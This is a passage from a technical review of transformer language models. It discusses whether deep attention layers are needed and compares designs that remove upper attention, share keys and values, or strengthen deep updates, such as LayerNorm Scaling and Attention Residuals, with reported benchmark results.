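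Another way to find the layer where tokens stop gathering information from the prompt is to block attention to part of the prompt from a chosen layer onward. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) blocks attention to the instructions and example translations but leaves the sentence to be translated readable. If the model still translates well, the later tokens already carry the task information by that layer. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same method to two-step tasks and reports that the model learns each step from the examples at a different depth. There may therefore be no single layer where gathering ends, even for one prompt.

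Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three stages instead. The model first mixes information broadly across tokens, then stops most mixing during a long sink phase, and finally refines each token with more localized attention. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the same sequence in a separately trained model, where attention spread out again in the last layers as the sinks faded.

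The two accounts differ on the middle of the network, partly because they rely on different measurements. The "mixing score" of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues is the average entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly. A head that puts all its weight on one earlier token and copies a number from it has zero entropy, so the score would count this as no mixing. The two layers that matter for sums in Llama-3-8B are among those where mixing has supposedly stopped. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that the strength of the middle-layer sinks in Pythia 410M depends on the prompt, while early mixing hardly changes. A head may therefore put its weight on the sink for one text and copy from an earlier token for another.

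The two accounts also disagree about the last layers. The two-stage account implies that attention has nothing left to read there. Local attention would explain why noise and skipped attention near the top still hurt Mistral and Yi on SQuAD. But local attention includes a token's attention to itself, and Zhai's measurements suggest that head outputs increasingly resemble the token's own value vector toward the top. No one has measured how much of this late attention moves information between tokens.

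## Training models with less deep attention or with stronger deep updates

Removing an attention sublayer from a trained model cannot show whether the model needed it during training, because the other weights adapted to it. The sublayer may have helped the model learn features that other layers now compute. Conversely, even if removing a sublayer severely degrades a trained model, a model trained without it from the start may perform nearly as well.

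Comparing models trained with different deep layers avoids this problem and can help distinguish between two explanations for the small updates. The first is that the deep sublayers are wasted capacity, because they could do useful work but the design or training keeps them weak. If so, strengthening their updates should improve the model. The second is that the small updates reflect a useful division of labor, in which early layers gather context and late layers process it. If so, a model with no attention in its upper layers should perform just as well, with those parameters used elsewhere.

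### What a fair comparison holds equal

A model without deep attention is smaller and takes less computation to train, so it may do worse for that reason alone. In a fair test, both models have the same number of parameters, the same training text and the same amount of computation, but it is hard to match all three. Attention needs more arithmetic per parameter than an MLP does, so replacing attention with MLPs at an equal parameter count reduces computation. Tuning settings such as the learning rate for the ordinary model also favors that model.

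### Language models without upper attention

Kumar and Srinivasan's ShishuLM comes close to this standard. Its upper layers contain only MLPs, and a few extra MLPs make up for the parameters of the missing attention sublayers. After smaller trials, Kumar and Srinivasan kept about two-thirds of the attention sublayers and trained five model sizes on 50 billion tokens each, with the same settings as the ordinary models. Each table cell gives the ordinary model first and ShishuLM second. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

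| Parameters | Attention sublayers | MLPs | Validation perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30 → 20 | 30 → 33 | 14.55 → 14.44 | 37.6% → 38.3% |
| 350M | 32 → 22 | 32 → 35 | 12.49 → 12.60 | 38.8% → 39.9% |
| 600M | 40 → 25 | 40 → 45 | 11.70 → 11.65 | 40.0% → 40.3% |
| 1B | 54 → 36 | 54 → 59 | 11.03 → 11.03 | 40.7% → 40.8% |
| 1.5B | 54 → 36 | 54 → 59 | 10.67 → 10.54 | 40.7% → 41.5% |

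Perplexity doesn't differ by much more than 1% at any size, and ShishuLM is worse only at 350 million parameters. By this measure, attention in the top third of the network was therefore dispensable. By a rough count for texts of 2,048 tokens, ShishuLM also uses about 8% less computation per token in the smallest model and 4% less in the largest.

The benchmark scores add little to the perplexities. Random guessing would average about 33% on these seven tasks, so even the largest models score only about eight points above chance. The table leaves out an eighth task, BoolQ, because it distorts the comparison. The smallest model's BoolQ score rises from 37.6% to 62.1%, which accounts for most of its reported average gain of 3.7 points. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so the jump may just reflect a switch from mostly answering "no" to mostly answering "yes".

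None of these tasks requires the model to write out a calculation or find a fact in a long document, the abilities that suffer most when attention is removed from trained models. Kumar and Srinivasan list reasoning as an open question. They also removed attention only from the top layers. If a model could do equally well without every third attention sublayer, their result would show that attention is redundant in general rather than specifically in the deep layers.

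A variant of ShishuLM suggests that the extra MLPs matter mainly because the upper layers need enough processing steps. Kumar and Srinivasan made each pair of neighboring MLP-only layers share weights, which reduces the parameters but keeps the number of steps. This shrank the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 16%, yet its perplexity of 10.75 was less than 1% above the ordinary model's. At 600 million parameters, the variant was 2.6% worse than the ordinary model.

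### An earlier result from speech recognition

Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020) had already tried this replacement in speech recognition. In *When Can Self-Attention Be Replaced by Feed Forward Layers?*, they trained models with a 12-layer encoder, the part that processes the sound, and used MLP-only layers in place of its top layers. On recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, the character error rate was 3.5% with attention in all 12 layers, 3.4% with one layer replaced, 3.6% with two, 3.8% with three and 4.2% with six.

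Dropping the top two layers entirely gave an error rate of 4.0%, so the MLPs in those layers were useful. On telephone conversations, replacing two layers slightly lowered the error rate, but replacing three raised it.

In the ordinary encoder, some heads in the top layer attended almost entirely to their own position, which explains why an MLP could replace attention there. But only the top sixth of the attention layers was dispensable in a task where the relevant sounds are usually close together. The encoder can also attend to later positions, unlike a decoder-only language model.

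### Long-range memory works better in late layers

*Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?* (Rae and Razavi, 2020), a study of long texts, suggests the opposite. It used Transformer-XL, a language model that reads text in windows and stores its states from earlier windows so that later tokens can attend to them. Rae and Razavi cut this memory from 2,304 positions to 128 in most layers during training. The memory has no parameters, so all the models were the same size.

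The table gives the perplexity of an 18-layer model on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Layers with long-range memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All 18 | 18.3 |
| 3, evenly spaced | 18.4 |
| Last 3 | 18.6 |
| First 3 | 20.1 |

Models with long memory in only three late layers do almost as well as models with it in 18 layers, but models with it in three early layers do much worse. In a 24-layer model that predicts Wikipedia text character by character, long memory in the final layer alone worked better than long memory in the lower 12 layers. Long memory in four middle layers also worked less well than in the last four layers or in four evenly spaced ones.

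Rae and Razavi suggest that a model should first combine nearby tokens into words and names, and only then search for earlier occurrences of them. This suggests short-range mixing in early layers and long-range mixing in late layers, which contradicts the simple picture in which early layers gather all the context and late layers only process it.

The result is still compatible with ShishuLM. The last attention sublayer in the largest ShishuLM comes after 35 complete layers, so it can search distant text after much local processing. A model trained without upper attention from the start can learn to read distant text in lower layers, but a model that has learned to do this near the top cannot relearn it lower down if researchers remove those sublayers after training. However, ShishuLM's training texts were only 2,048 tokens long, and Rae and Razavi's results suggest that longer texts would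 be a harder test of leaving attention out of the upper layers.

### Sharing keys and values across layers

A less drastic design keeps attention in the upper layers but stops them from computing their own keys and values. Each layer $l$ above some layer $m$ computes a new query and compares it with the keys from layer $m$:

$$\mathrm{head}_i^{(l)} = \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i^{(l)} \cdot k_j^{(m)}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) v_j^{(m)}$$

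The layer can still attend to a different token than layer $m$ did, and its own output projection can transform the copied information differently. But the information it can get about earlier tokens is fixed at layer $m$.

Kumar and Srinivasan describe several ways to share keys and values across layers. *You Only Cache Once* (2024) computes them in the first half of the network and reuses them in the second, which halves the cache. Another method shares them between pairs of neighboring layers and saves about the same amount. A third computes them only near the top and has the lower layers use them, so sharing does not in itself require deep attention to be redundant.

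When the whole upper half of a model shares keys and values, what the upper layers compute at one token can no longer reach later tokens through attention, so it can affect only the prediction at that token. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers of Llama models already behave much like this, and the experiments that freeze earlier tokens impose a similar restriction. As in those experiments, a model that did equally well with shared keys and values could still be moving a lot of information between tokens in its deep layers.

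Kumar and Srinivasan compare ShishuLM only with ordinary models. Adding a third model, whose upper layers attend to shared keys and values, would show whether reading other tokens late in the network is useful when those layers don't have to recompute the tokens' keys and values.

### LayerNorm Scaling

The opposite approach tries to make deep layers contribute more. Sun and colleagues, who blame the growth of the residual stream for weak deep layers, propose LayerNorm Scaling. It divides the normalized input of both sublayers in block $l$ by the square root of $l$:

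$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\right)$$

This slows the growth of the residual stream and adds no parameters. Sun and colleagues report that it lowers perplexity by 5% to 8% in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. The benefit shrinks when developers combine it with scaled initialization, a common practice that also makes updates smaller at the start of training. Sun and colleagues advise against using both.

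It is not obvious that this formula strengthens deep updates. Suppose again that all updates are uncorrelated and that a sublayer's output is proportional to its input. The updates in block $l$ then have length $1/\sqrt{l}$, and the attention-to-input norm ratio is

$$r_l = \frac{1/\sqrt{l}}{\sqrt{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{l-1} 1/k}}$$

In block 40, this is about 0.05, compared with 0.11 without the scaling. The scaling shortens the stream, but it shrinks the deep updates even more. Training can reverse this, because the normalization's learned scale factors could cancel the $1/\sqrt{l}$. The two designs can therefore represent the same models and differ only in where training starts and how it proceeds. If deep layers end up contributing more with the scaling, this difference in training must be the cause.

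*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* independently tested LayerNorm Scaling and found little benefit. It trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss of the smaller model from 2.18 to 2.16 but raised that of the larger from 1.96 to 1.97. In the larger model, accuracy on short synthetic reasoning tasks rose from 34.8% to 44.4%, while accuracy on math word problems fell from 13.8% to 11.0%. The scaling also did not make the models use their deep layers more.

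LayerNorm Scaling may also have a depth limit. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared ways of stabilizing very deep models, using the best learning rate for each. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256.

### Attention Residuals

Other designs change the residual stream itself. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the running sum with a weighted average that each sublayer computes for itself. Here $l$ counts sublayers, $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$:

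$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \mathrm{softmax}_{i<l}\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)$$

The vector $w_l$ is learned, and the weights add up to one. This is attention across layers at a single token, so it moves no information between tokens. A version that uses fewer resources first sums the outputs within groups of sublayers, then averages over the groups.

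The weights let a single update dominate the input of a later sublayer. If there are 79 earlier outputs, all of length 1 and uncorrelated, the latest one is 11% as long as their sum in an ordinary residual stream. If a later sublayer instead gives the latest output a weight of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among the remaining 78, the weighted latest output is almost nine times as long as the weighted sum of the others.

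Any improvement must come from the weights that the model learns, because preventing the stream from growing is not enough by itself. Every $w_l$ is zero at the start of training, so each sublayer receives a plain average of the earlier outputs. This average has the same direction as their ordinary sum, and normalization removes the difference in length.

In the Kimi Team's experiments, the less resource-intensive version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. All versions used settings chosen for the ordinary model, which makes the comparison conservative. The team then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It matched or beat an ordinary counterpart on all 15 benchmarks. Scores rose from 73.5% to 74.6% on MMLU, from 53.5% to 57.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems,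 and from 36.9% to 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The GPQA-Diamond gain is the largest of these but is uncertain, since the test has only 198 questions.

Other groups confirm that the method helps. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a saving equivalent to 1.35 times the computation, although it was promoting a rival design. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) tested 32 variants in models with half a billion parameters, and all had a lower loss than the ordinary model.

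Developers have also adopted it. Su reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into eight groups, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with groups of four layers. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which carry several residual streams in parallel and learn how each sublayer reads from and writes to them. They report a saving of 1.30 times from that design.

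### Did deep attention become more useful?

These gains support the wasted-capacity reading for networks as a whole. The Kimi Team trained 25 pairs of models, varying the shape between pairs while keeping computation equal and the number of active parameters nearly equal. Attention Residuals lowered the loss by 0.049 to 0.063 in the deepest, narrowest shapes and by 0.019 to 0.049 in the others. The best shape was also deeper with Attention Residuals, so the method seems to make additional layers more worthwhile.

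It is less clear that stronger deep updates are the cause. When the Kimi Team let each sublayer read only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs, the loss was 1.764, barely better than the ordinary model's 1.766. With access to all earlier outputs, it was 1.737. If the benefit came mainly from giving recent updates more weight, the restricted version should have captured much of it. Deep layers seem to benefit more from retrieving particular outputs of early layers. But the restricted version also discards all the older outputs, and the harm from discarding them could hide a gain from stronger recent updates.

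In a 16-block model, each sublayer's largest learned weight was generally on the output immediately before it, and this pattern was stronger for MLPs than for attention. For an MLP, that output comes from the attention sublayer in the same block, so the MLPs relied heavily on attention. This contrasts with the ratio of 0.08 in the last block of LLaMA-13B.

This still isn't evidence that deep attention moved more information between tokens. Without a running sum, an attention sublayer may have to pass along what the token already contained, which would partly explain a large weight on its output. A more direct test would remove deep attention from both of the 48-billion-parameter models and compare how much their performance drops, especially on retrieval tasks.

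Qin and colleagues' own design adds short convolutions, which combine each sublayer's output at a token with its outputs at up to 11 preceding tokens. The design raised the saving from 1.35 to 1.58 times the computation. Some of the improvement may come from the additional token mixing outside attention, but the design also adds parallel streams, and the convolutions operate at every depth.

### Stronger late attention without a new design

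*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* provides measurements of attention alone in models that have the same architecture as ordinary pre-norm models and differ only in how they were trained. Training starts with four layers and repeatedly inserts copies of four layers from the middle until the 1.7-billion-parameter model has 24.

These models show that pre-norm does not force deep attention updates to be small. Through the middle of the network, their attention-to-input norm ratio rises within each group of four layers instead of simply declining with depth, and its highest peak there is at layer 20. Skipping late layers also harms them more than it harms the ordinary model, whose accuracy on one reasoning task is already near its final value by layer 18.

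The grown models had a loss of 1.96 or 1.97, almost the same as the ordinary model's 1.96, but they answered 16.1% to 18.6% of math word problems correctly, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model. Ordinary training may therefore waste capacity in deep layers that matters for reasoning but hardly affects average loss. This also weakens the case for leaving out upper attention, which rests mainly on average loss. However, growing a model also changes its MLPs and makes it more likely to repeat similar computations, so the larger attention updates may be a side effect.

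### Layers that average out errors

Layers may also be useful without each doing a different job. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the depth-dependent part of a language model's loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers. It proposes that many layers do similar work and their errors partly cancel, as in an average of repeated measurements.

If the depth-dependent part of the loss is $c/L$ for a model with $L$ layers, training with 79 layers instead of 80 raises that part by only 1.3%, but training with 40 doubles it. Each layer is therefore nearly redundant by itself, even though the layers together reduce the loss. They still use depth inefficiently, since a network in which each layer built on the last might achieve more with the same number of layers.

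The averaging account is about whole layers and does not require each one to contain attention. If similar layers mainly reduce one another's errors at the current token, the extra MLPs in ShishuLM could do this just as well as attention, provided the lower layers had already brought in information from other tokens.
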